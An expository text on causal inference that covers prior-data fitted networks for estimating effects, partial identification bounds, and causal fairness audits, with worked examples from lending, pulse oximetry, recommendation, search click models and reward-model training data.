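A neural causal model has to be trained afresh for each dataset. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, that takes a whole dataset as its input. Its training for causal questions repeats four steps:

1. Draw a causal model at random, including its graph, functions and noise.
2. Generate an observational dataset from the model.
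3. Intervene on the treatment in the same model and generate outcomes.
4. Give the network the observational dataset, the treatment value and one case's characteristics, and adjust its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the outcome from step 3.

After training, the parameters stay fixed. The analyst enters a real dataset, and the network returns a prediction in one pass.

This procedure approximates Bayesian inference. The random generator in step 1 acts as the prior, because it determines how common each kind of causal model is before anyone sees the data. The ideal prediction, the posterior, averages over all these models and gives more weight to those that make the observed dataset more probable. An analyst who uses a PFN thus accepts the assumptions in its generator, even if the software doesn't require a graph.

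Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, trained such a network on simulated models with a wide mixture of graphs, including some in which a hidden confounder makes the effect non-identifiable. The user only marks which column is the treatment. In tests on six types of simulated graph, Do-PFN predicted the results of interventions better than ordinary regression methods and about as well as methods that had the true graph.

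Robertson and colleagues prove that the training minimises the average discrepancy between the predicted and true distributions of outcomes under an intervention. They stress that this average is taken over the simulated models and does not mean the network can recover every effect. Where an effect is not identifiable, they want the prediction to be suitably uncertain. In one of the six graphs, a hidden confounder rules out a precise answer, and Do-PFN's predictions were wide, with intervals that contained the true outcomes about as often as they should.

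That is a reasonable aim, because if the data are compatible with effects of 0, 0.24 and 0.54, a wide posterior represents the uncertainty better than a precise estimate. But Do-PFN predicts outcomes, and the spread of predicted outcomes reflects both uncertainty about the effect and ordinary differences between people. For a yes-or-no outcome, the two are impossible to separate. If models A, B and C were the only candidates and equally probable, the predicted risk of cancer if everyone smoked would be (0.62 + 0.50 + 0.77) / 3 = 0.63. A network that assigned all its probability to a risk of 0.63 would give the same output.

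The intervals are also reliable only for data that resemble the simulations. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on how well the generator reflects real causal systems, and that nobody has yet worked out how the network's uncertainty relates to the formal bounds.

### Admitting only identifiable settings

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, object to mixing identifiable and non-identifiable models. Their framework, CausalFM, trains networks for particular settings, such as back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment or instrumental variables. The generator for each setting produces only models in which the effect is identifiable. For instrumental variables, identifiability requires an assumption beyond the graph, namely that the outcome is the sum of one part that depends on the treatment and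 another that depends on the hidden confounder. The analyst has to use knowledge of the subject to choose the setting.

Their argument for this design is a theorem, numbered 4.3 in the paper. It concerns a setting in which a formula gives the effect from the observational distribution, and it uses two definitions:

- A prior is well specified if, whichever model in the setting is true, the effect computed from the posterior converges to the true effect as the data grow.
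- A model violates the setting if its observational distribution could occur in the setting but its effect differs from the one the formula gives.

The theorem states that a well-specified prior must give the violating models a total probability of zero. It assumes that the effect is a linear function of the interventional distribution, which is true of an average effect. It also assumes that the errors of the violating models do not cancel: among violating models with the same observational distribution, the average effect must differ from the formula's answer. (For a continuous prior, where no single distribution has positive probability, this has to hold conditionally on the observational distribution.)

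For example, suppose the setting is "no hidden confounding" and the analyst has only X and Y. The formula gives 0.54, which is correct for model C, but models A and B violate the setting. If the generator produces the three models equally often, the posterior average is (0.24 + 0 + 0.54) / 3 = 0.26, however many records there are and even if C is the true model. The assumption about cancellation excludes the case where other violating models, with effects above 0.54, bring the average back to 0.54.

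The theorem shows that a mixed prior cannot be relied on to give the formula's answer when the setting is right, but not that the formula's answer is better when the analyst is unsure of the setting. If model A is true, a network trained only on unconfounded models will converge to 0.54, and its narrow posterior will exclude the true 0.24. A posterior spread over all three models would at least include it. Ma and colleagues reply that if the prior allows confounding of any strength, effects can be biased by any amount, which makes the posterior uninformative. A prior that allows only weak confounding would avoid this, but they point out that this restriction is itself an assumption users need to know about. They recommend sensitivity analysis for analysts who doubt their setting.

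Ma and colleagues compared CausalFM with Do-PFN and with methods designed for each setting. The errors below are root mean squared errors in the predicted effects for people with given characteristics.

| Data | CausalFM | Do-PFN | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-door, ten simulated datasets | **0.515** | 0.586 | 0.563 (X-learner) |
| Back-door, job-training records with simulated outcomes | **0.478** | 0.482 | 0.652 (RA-learner) |
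| Binary instrument | **0.422** | 0.523 | 0.427 (DeepIV) |
| Continuous instrument | 0.579 | 0.675 | **0.516** (DeepIV) |
| Front-door | **0.847** | 1.274 | 0.889 (front-door formula with neural networks) |

With a continuous instrument, DeepIV was clearly better than CausalFM, and KIV, another specialised method, was marginally better at 0.577. Most of the other gaps are small compared with the reported standard deviations, which range from 0.16 to 0.34 for CausalFM. CausalFM and Do-PFN were practically tied on the job-training records and differed most clearly in the front-door result.

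CausalFM's own developers ran this comparison, and all the outcomes were simulated. CausalFM used a network for the correct setting, whereas Do-PFN had to infer each column's role from the data. In practice, CausalFM would have this advantage only if the analyst chose the correct network. The results are therefore better evidence of the value of correct causal knowledge than of which network to use when that knowledge is missing.

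### A posterior whose range matches the bounds

When an effect is not identifiable, a wide posterior is useful only if it covers all the values that the data allow. A generator that never produces certain models can leave some of these values out. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, solve this problem for variables with finitely many values. Their generator first draws a graph, including each possible edge with a fixed probability. It then draws the share of each response type, such as people whom smoking harms or people whom it protects, in the canonical models described earlier. Every graph and every combination of shares is possible, so the prior has full support, meaning that it leaves out no causal model of the recorded variables.

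They prove that, as the data grow, the posterior of an ideally trained network converges to the prior restricted to models that reproduce P(v). The posterior's range, from the smallest to the largest value in its support, therefore converges to the tightest possible bounds.

Their main experiment used two binary variables and included both interventional and counterfactual probabilities. For comparison, they ran an existing sampling method separately for each possible graph and combined the resulting intervals. Coverage is the proportion of intervals that contained their target.

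| Method | Records | Coverage | Average width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 10 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 4 ms |
| Pretrained network | 400 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 25 ms |
| Sampling | 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1,053 ms |
| Sampling | 400 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1,521 ms |

The network was 60 to 250 times faster, not counting training time, and gave narrower intervals for small samples. Neither method reached the exact bounds with 400 records. The exact interval for P(y | do(x)) has width 1 − P(x), which averages 0.5 over the two values of x.

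For two binary variables, however, the exact bounds take one line of arithmetic, so speed matters little. It would matter more in larger problems, but the only larger case Bellot and Dhir tested had three binary variables, with the instrumental-variable graph fixed in advance. With 400 records, the network's intervals covered their target in 98.5 per cent of cases and averaged 0.47 in width, compared with 100 per cent and 0.60 for sampling.

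### Why more data do not remove the prior

When an effect is not identifiable, the prior continues to matter however much data accumulate, unlike in most Bayesian analyses. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each causal model by the probability of the data under that model. Every possible dataset of X and Y has the same probability under models A, B and C, so the ratios of their weights stay the same however many records the analyst has. If the generator produced model C twice as often as model B, C will remain twice as probable as B. Bellot and Dhir's convergence proof relies on this fact.

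If a prior has full support, the two ends of the posterior are fixed, but the shape between them still depends on the prior. The smoking data without tar, with the graph X → Y and X ↔ Y, provide an example. The prior for the shares of the eight response types is a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. When α = 1, all combinations of shares are equally likely, and a larger α favours equal shares. Both priors in the next table have full support, and the figures are for unlimited data.

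| | Middle 95 per cent of the posterior for the effect |
|---|---|
| α = 1 | −0.04 to 0.58 |
| α = 10 | 0.15 to 0.39 |
| Exact bounds | −0.23 to 0.77 |

With α = 10, an analyst would conclude that smoking almost certainly causes cancer. This conclusion comes from the prior alone, since model B fits the data perfectly with an effect of zero. The prior entirely determines how each observed group divides into response types, and it favours an even split more strongly as α grows.

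An analyst can avoid this by using the full range of the posterior, as the theorem requires. But a trained network typically gives every possible value at least a tiny probability, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff, and the shape of the prior then affects the result. Bellot and Dhir also prove a guarantee for 95 per cent sets, but it applies to sets constructed to contain the whole interval of compatible effects with 95 per cent probability. It does not cover the middle 95 per cent of the posterior for the effect, which can be much too narrow, as the table shows.

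### Predicting the bounds themselves

It is safer for the network to predict the lower and upper bounds on the effect. Unlike the effect itself, the bounds are determined by P(v), so more data can outweigh the prior. Javurek and colleagues predict bounds for sensitivity analysis, where the user specifies how strong the hidden confounder may be.

Training the network requires correct bounds, but simulating an intervention gives only the model's own effect, not the lowest and highest effects compatible with its data. For each simulated model, Javurek and colleagues therefore search for a distribution of the hidden confounder that makes the effect as large or as small as possible, with a penalty for exceeding the permitted strength of confounding. They vary the penalty to obtain bounds for many strengths. Once trained, the network returns bounds for a new dataset orders of magnitude faster than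 methods that repeat the optimisation for every dataset.

Other researchers train the network to predict whether an effect is identifiable. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (Talupula and Sharma, 2026) describes a network for industrial time series that gives each estimated effect a "probability of identifiability". The network learns to estimate this probability from labelled simulations and uses it to rank possible causal links between sensors. Talupula and Sharma call these outputs learned heuristics, not formal guarantees.

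Data alone may not be enough to determine whether an effect is identifiable. Models A and C produce the same records of X and Y, but only an analyst who can rule out hidden confounding, as in C, can identify the effect. A network that is given only the records must return the same probability for both models, and this probability will reflect how often the generator of its training data produced each kind. Knowing the order of events in a time series does not rule out a hidden cause either.

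Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, make this dependence on the prior explicit by redefining identifiability. They call an effect identifiable, relative to a prior and a class of estimators, if some estimator in the class comes within a chosen error ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. They test this by training a network on simulated models and measuring its errors. By this standard, an effect can be identifiable even if its graph contains a hedge. In the smoking example with α = 10, an estimate of 0.27 would be within 0.13 of the truth in about 95 per cent of the simulated models that fit the data.

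The definition suits questions that the ID algorithm does not address, such as how much a small experiment would help. In one simulation with a hidden confounder, adding experimental records to observational ones greatly improved the estimates. Using only experimental records gave worse estimates than using only observational ones, because the treatment values in the experiment were distributed differently from those in the target population.

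But the result also depends on the choice of network and its training. When Bynum and colleagues estimated effects for individual people, some results became substantially worse with larger datasets. In another case, one network architecture explained 47 per cent of the variation in individual effects and another explained 89 per cent on the same kind of data. Unlike a failure of the ID algorithm, a negative result may therefore mean only that the analyst should try a different network.

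## Checking debiasing in fairness audits, recommendation and preference data

"Debiasing" is routine in fairness audits, in recommender systems and in the human ratings used to train language models, but the word covers two operations. One changes a model's outputs until they meet a statistical condition, such as equal approval rates for men and women. Anyone who has the outputs can check that condition, even when there are hidden confounders. The other is meant to recover a causal effect, such as how much an applicant's sex changes a lender's decisions, which is possible only if the effect is identifiable.

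*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an invented example in which the two differ. An automated system decides which teachers to fire, and teachers suspect it penalises those who start the year with a weak class. Most weak classes are in poor areas.

| Probability of being fired | Weak class | Strong class |
|---|---|---|
| Poor area | 0.01 | 0.02 |
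| Rich area | 0.25 | 0.0675 |
| Observed average | **0.058** | **0.058** |
| If every teacher had such a class | **0.13** | **0.044** |

The system passes a test of equal rates, although a weak class almost triples the risk. We can calculate this effect with the back-door formula because the data include the school's location. Without the location, the graph would contain the bow arc, and the records would not determine the effect.

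An auditor with access to the system would not need the records, because they could change the class level in the input, keep the location fixed and run the software again. But this works only for questions about the software. It cannot show how a person's sex has affected her education or income, which the software takes as inputs.

### Questions about two worlds at once

Many fairness measures concern what would have happened to a particular person, such as whether the bank would have given a rejected applicant a loan if she had been a man. This probability is written P(y_x′ | x, y), where Y_x′ is the value that Y would have taken for the same person under do(x′). A counterfactual combines the actual world with an altered one, whereas an interventional distribution describes only the altered world. The two worlds may contradict each other, and no experiment can both give a person a treatment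 and withhold it.

Some of these questions can still be answered. If the treatment has two values, an experiment and ordinary records together determine P(y_x | x′) in any graph. In the smoking example, an experiment would supply the cancer rate that non-smokers would have if they smoked (0.47), which the records lack.

For the general case, Shpitser and Pearl, in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, extended their algorithm in 2007. The new version, ID*, works as follows:

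1. Draw one copy of the graph for each world in the question. The copies share their hidden variables, because they describe the same person.
2. Merge copies of a variable that must have the same value in both worlds, and delete everything that is not an ancestor of a variable in the question.
3. Split the result into c-components.
4. Report failure if a c-component needs two different values of the same variable. Otherwise its probability is an ordinary interventional one.

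A companion algorithm, IDC*, handles questions with a condition, such as "among people who smoke". Both algorithms express their answers in terms of experimental results, so an analyst without experiments has to run ID on each part of the answer. Both are also complete, so if either fails, even the results of every possible experiment would not settle the question.

With tar recorded, for example, the observational data determine how many smokers would have had cancer if they had never smoked:

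P(y_x′ | x) = Σ_m P(m | x′) P(y | x, m) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53

The amount of tar comes from the world without smoking, and the genotype from the actual world. The two don't conflict, because smoking has no further influence on cancer once tar is fixed.

The simplest quantity that cannot be identified is the joint probability of Y under two treatments, P(y_x, y′_x′), even in the graph X → Y with no confounding. Y_x and Y_x′ depend on the same private random number, so they form one c-component, which requires two different values of X.

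Suppose researchers send employers applications under randomly chosen names, and 50 per cent of those with a man's name lead to an interview, compared with 40 per cent of those with a woman's name. These rates give the average effect, 10 percentage points, but not the share of applications whose outcome depends on the name. That share could be as low as 10 per cent, if a woman's name loses an interview for 10 per cent of applications and wins none, or as high as 90 per cent, if it loses an interview for 50 per cent and wins one for another 40 per cent. A larger experiment would not narrow this range, because a recruiter who has read an application cannot judge it afresh under another name. If a deterministic program screened the applications instead, an auditor could count the affected ones by submitting each application under both names.

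### Effects along particular paths

The law and common moral views often treat some routes from a protected attribute to a decision as acceptable and others as discrimination. Researchers try to separate them with path-specific effects, which are defined using nested counterfactuals such as Y_{x₁, W_{x₀}}, the outcome if X were x₁ but the intermediate variable W had the value it would have had under x₀. Comparing this with Y_{x₀} gives the natural direct effect, the part of the effect that does not pass through W.

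Whether such an effect is identifiable depends on the path. Suppose a person's sex (X) affects whether they have a full-time work history (W), which affects their credit score (Z), and a lender uses both W and Z to decide on a loan (Y). An auditor who accepts the direct use of work history but objects to the credit score wants the effect along X → W → Z → Y alone. This effect is not identifiable because it involves two values of W for the same person. For a man, the credit score would reflect the work history he would have had as a woman, while the lender would see his actual history. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, call this pattern the kite graph and credit this result to Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005).

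Here are some invented numbers:

- 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women have a full-time history.
- 90 per cent of people with a full-time history have a good credit score, and 10 per cent of the rest.
- The lender approves 80 per cent of applicants who have both, and 20 per cent of everyone else.

There are no hidden confounders, and the approval rate is 0.524 for men and 0.416 for women, so the total effect is −0.108. The effect along the disputed path depends on how many people would have a full-time history both as men and as women. It is −0.096 if 40 per cent would and −0.288 if nobody would. No data can distinguish these cases, because each person has only one history. If the lender added points for each factor, the effect would be identifiable, because it would depend only on the percentage who would have a full-time history as men and the percentage who would as women. But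 the graph cannot express that restriction on the functions.

Average effects along each path can also hide harm to individuals. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, describe a population of two equal groups. In one group, a treatment does harm directly and an equal amount of good through a mediator, and in the other the effects are reversed. Nobody is worse off overall and both average effects are zero, yet each path harms half the population. The share that a path harms is a joint probability of two outcomes, so Yan and colleagues derive bounds for it instead of a single number.

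### What the standard fairness model assumes

Audits often use a template called the standard fairness model, which spares the analyst from drawing a complete graph. It sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute X, the outcome Y, mediators W that X may influence, and confounders Z that it does not. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, build software on this template. It allows hidden causes shared by X and Z, but none between the other groups. The direct effect is then

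Σ_z Σ_w [P(y | x₁, z, w) − P(y | x₀, z, w)] P(w | x₀, z) P(z)

The earlier tests show what happens if the template is wrong:

| Extra hidden confounder | Total effect of X | Split into direct and indirect |
|---|---|---|
| X ↔ Y | not identifiable | not identifiable |
| X ↔ W | not identifiable | not identifiable |
| W ↔ Y | identifiable | not identifiable |

The direct effect in the last row combines W as it would be under x₀ with Y as it would be under x₁. If W and Y share a hidden cause, they fall in one c-component with conflicting values of X. In a study of loans, for example, unrecorded family wealth could easily influence both an applicant's education (W) and the lender's decision (Y).

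Classifying variables as confounders or mediators is also an assumption. Berarducci and colleagues analyse the Adult dataset, which contains American census records, in two ways. When they treat education as the confounder and working hours as the mediator, women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect of gender accounts for about 16 of these points. When they treat household relationship and native country as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators, the gap is about 17 points, but the total causal effect is only half a point. Almost all of the gap then counts as spurious, meaning it comes from causes associated with gender rather than from gender itself.

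The second result is doubtful. The relationship variable has values such as "husband" and "wife", which largely reveal a person's gender. Adjusting for it means comparing men and women within categories that contain almost only men or almost only women, so positivity fails or nearly fails. Gender also determines which of the two labels a married person receives, but in this model gender must not affect a confounder.

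### Audits that report intervals

Wu and colleagues compute the tightest bounds on path-specific and counterfactual effects with a linear program over response types, the method described earlier for ordinary effects. They count a decision as fair if the effect lies within 0.1 of zero. Of eight groups in the Adult data, four have effects clearly outside this range, one has an effect inside it, and the bounds are too wide to classify the other three. An earlier method, which also assumed no hidden confounding, placed only three clearly outside.

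Hidden confounding makes such verdicts much harder to reach. Wu and colleagues report four intervals from simulated data in which one hidden confounder affects all the variables, and each interval was 1 wide. One ran from −0.45 to 0.55, when the true effect was 0.15.

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) audited COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They used the FCI algorithm and background knowledge to choose a graph, allowed hidden confounders, and estimated how three attributes affect the probability of a score above 5 out of 10. With the signs used in this table, the three parts add up to the observed gap.

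| Comparison | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American and others | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| Over 30 and under 30 | −0.20 | −0.45 to −0.03 | −0.11 to −0.04 | −0.26 to 0.32 |
| Men and women | 0.06 | 0 | −0.02 to 0.17 | −0.13 to 0.15 |

The zeros for race follow from the chosen graph, which has no directed path from race to the score, so any dataset would have produced them. The spurious effect therefore equals the observed gap, and its narrow interval gives no further information about causes. Rho and colleagues nevertheless describe it as the rise in high scores if other defendants had been African-American, although in their graph changing a person's race would not change their score. When they introduce the method, they suggest that a judge's racial bias may affect a defendant's criminal record. An arrow from race to criminal record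 would allow an indirect effect, and they do warn that their findings depend on the graph.

The results for age are more informative, but mostly about the direction of the effect. The estimated direct effect ranges from 3 to 45 points, and another estimate of it in the same study ranges from −0.24 to just above zero. These intervals contain the middle 95 per cent of a Bayesian posterior and, as in the earlier smoking example, can be much narrower than the exact bounds.

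*Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) assumes a limit on the strength of the confounder, as in sensitivity analysis. It then trains a predictor whose worst-case direct, indirect and spurious effects stay small. In one simulation, an ordinary predictor had an indirect effect between −0.25 and −0.14. Training for fairness on the assumption of no hidden confounding reduced the effect to between −0.04 and −0.02, and the paper's method reduced it to between −0.02 and −0.01.

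Their task is easier than auditing past human decisions because the predictor's formula is known. The remaining uncertainty is how the mediators would respond to a change in the protected attribute. The method adjusts a model's outputs, but its fairness condition is causal, so the guarantee holds only if the real confounder is no stronger than the assumed limit.

### Pulse oximeters and résumé screeners

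A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen through the skin and tends to read too high for patients with dark skin, so doctors may miss a dangerous lack of oxygen. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked how this error affects the use of mechanical ventilation in intensive care.

Their graph has two groups of mediators between race X and ventilation Y. V contains the oximeter reading, the more accurate result of a blood test and the difference between them. W contains other measurements after admission, such as lactate and breathing rate, and may influence V. The target is the difference between the outcome for Black patients and the outcome if their oxygen values had arisen as they do for White patients with the same W. Its second part is

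Σ_z Σ_w Σ_v E[Y | x₁, w, v, z] P(v | x₀, w, z) P(w | x₁, z) P(z)

where x₁ stands for Black, x₀ for White, and Z for characteristics before admission, such as age and earlier illnesses.

| Effect through oxygen values | eICU (many US hospitals) | MIMIC-IV (one Boston hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 37,222 | 4,897 |
| Share of patients ventilated | −0.21 points | −0.46 points |
| Duration of ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

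Zhang and colleagues conclude that the discrepancy hardly affects who receives ventilation but may affect how long they receive it. They acknowledge that the effect is not identifiable if V and W share a hidden cause. A shared cause seems quite likely here, because an unrecorded lung condition could affect both a patient's breathing rate and the true oxygen level in the blood. V also includes that true level, so the estimate mixes device errors with real differences in oxygen. The reported confidence intervals, such as 6.9 to 7.9 hours for the Boston data, account for neither problem.

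An auditor who creates the inputs can avoid hidden confounders. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 résumés from American population statistics and had eight language and vision-language models score them. They separated effects through qualifications, which an employer may be able to justify, from effects through names and addresses. In 6 of 120 test cases, direct and indirect effects of opposite sign cancelled, so comparing average scores would not have revealed them.

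Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not state the applicant's sex or race. They explain that the models infer the attribute from other details. Strictly speaking, this effect is indirect, because a model that sees only the résumé can react only to what is in it. The effect must run through details that the recorded mediators leave out, perhaps differences between names that the analysis grouped together. The finding still shows that deleting the explicit information is not enough, though it leaves open how much of the effect an employer could justify.

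### How much an auditor may claim

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) argue that the strength of a fairness claim should match the evidence for the causal account behind it. They ran three causal discovery procedures on the same variables from the Adult data and found that a path could be present in one result, absent in another and unresolved in a third. They want auditors to document such disagreements and accept "indeterminate" as a legitimate result.

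Organisations may use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. If only identified effects counted, a company could protect itself by keeping poor records. Zanna and colleagues say that action need not wait until the uncertainty disappears. Their position is convincing if we separate claiming an effect from acting, because many actions do not require knowing the disputed effect. Comparing oximeter readings with blood tests shows the measurement error without any causal graph. A hospital can then buy better devices or order more blood tests, whether the effect on ventilation is two hours, seven or none. It would need to know the number of hours if it had to compensate patients for them.

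Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, as Yu and colleagues describe it, a plaintiff first shows a statistical difference in outcomes. The employer can then justify the difference by showing that it comes from job-related criteria. This is a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, because the plaintiff doesn't have to identify a causal effect. The employer has to make the causal argument, but it designed the procedure and can usually record more about it or run an experiment.

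### Exposure and clicks

In recommendation, the goal is usually to estimate how a user would respond to an item if the system showed it. The records contain responses only to items that users saw, which the system selected because it predicted users would like them. If that selection depends on anything unrecorded that also affects the response, the graph for exposure E and clicks Y is E → Y with E ↔ Y.

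Suppose half of all users are fans of science fiction. A service shows a new film to 80 per cent of the fans and 20 per cent of the others. Among users shown the film, 60 per cent of the fans and 20 per cent of the others click on it. The click rate among users shown the film is 52 per cent, but it would be 40 per cent if the service showed the film to everyone. An analyst who doesn't know who the fans are can say only that the second rate is between 26 and 76 per cent. Knowing that nobody clicks on a film they haven't been shown does not narrow this range.

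A common correction weights each response by one over the probability of exposure. This works if the probability accounts for everything that influenced both exposure and response. A platform that chooses what to show users is in a better position than most analysts, because it can log every input to the choice and add some randomness, which leaves no bidirected edge between exposure and response. The correction is much less reliable for ratings of films that users found on their own, because the platform has to estimate the probabilities from incomplete records.

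Inferring users' tastes from the items they saw, as the deconfounder does, still leaves the causal effect unidentified. Recorded proxies for taste can identify it when the conditions of the proximal formula hold.

### Whether two-tower click models are identified

Search engines face a related problem, because people click more on results near the top. In a two-tower model, one network scores a document's relevance and another scores the attention each position attracts. Developers train both on clicks and then rank documents by the relevance score alone. In a simple version, the probability of a click is attention multiplied by relevance.

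Suppose document A always appears first and gets clicks from 30 per cent of users, and document B always appears second and gets clicks from 20 per cent. Let attention to the first position be 1.

| Attention to second position | Relevance of A | Relevance of B | Better document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.25 | A |

Both rows fit the clicks perfectly, so the model is not identified. Swapping the documents for a few users would distinguish between the rows. If A's click rate falls to 15 per cent in second place, attention there is half as high as in first place, and B is the better document.

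One can check a larger system by linking two positions whenever the same document has appeared in both for the same query. The ratio of its click rates equals the ratio of attention the two positions receive, because the document's relevance cancels. If the links connect all positions, the clicks determine every ratio of attention. The overall scale remains undetermined, but it does not affect the ranking. Otherwise, one can still estimate the missing ratios by comparing similar documents in different positions, but the estimates depend on the assumed shape of the relevance function.

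Connected positions are not enough if the old ranking used information that the new model lacks. For example, a set of documents might look identical to the new model although half are good, with a relevance of 0.6, and half are poor, with a relevance of 0.2. Suppose the old system put 80 per cent of the good ones first and 80 per cent of the poor ones second, and true attention to the second position is 0.5. The click rates are then 0.52 in first place and 0.14 in second, so attention to the second position appears to be 0.14/0.52, or about 0.27. The model would multiply clicks in second place by 3.7 instead of 2 and overrate whatever appeared there. Random swaps prevent this error too, because they break the link between quality and position.

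Even with random swaps, the result depends on the assumption that attention and relevance multiply. That assumption fails if users trust the top result so much that they click on it even when it looks irrelevant.

### Ratings that train language models

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. A reward model learns to predict these judgements, and further training favours answers that it scores highly. The target is how much people would approve of an answer if the system gave it to them. The rater's context can be a hidden confounder if it influences both the answer and the judgement.

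Suppose half of an assistant's users want detail. The assistant remembers which ones from earlier conversations, but the training records do not include its memory. It gives long answers to 80 per cent of the users who want detail and to 20 per cent of the others.

| Approval rate | Long answer | Short answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want detail | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Other users | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
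| In the training records | 0.72 | 0.50 | **0.22** |
| If everyone got such an answer | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.10** |

A reward model trained on these records would exaggerate the value of length. A developer might respond by penalising long answers until the reward no longer varies with length. Anyone can check that this has equalised the reward, but it sets the effect of length to zero when the true average effect is 0.10. Even the correct average would not be ideal for either group, since one wants longer answers and the other wants shorter ones.

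Recording the remembered preference would allow back-door adjustment. The developer could also choose the length at random for a small share of answers. Showing each user a long and a short answer side by side, in random order, also removes this confounder, because the same person judges both. It does not remove selection bias, so if only users who care about detail vote, the result will describe only them.
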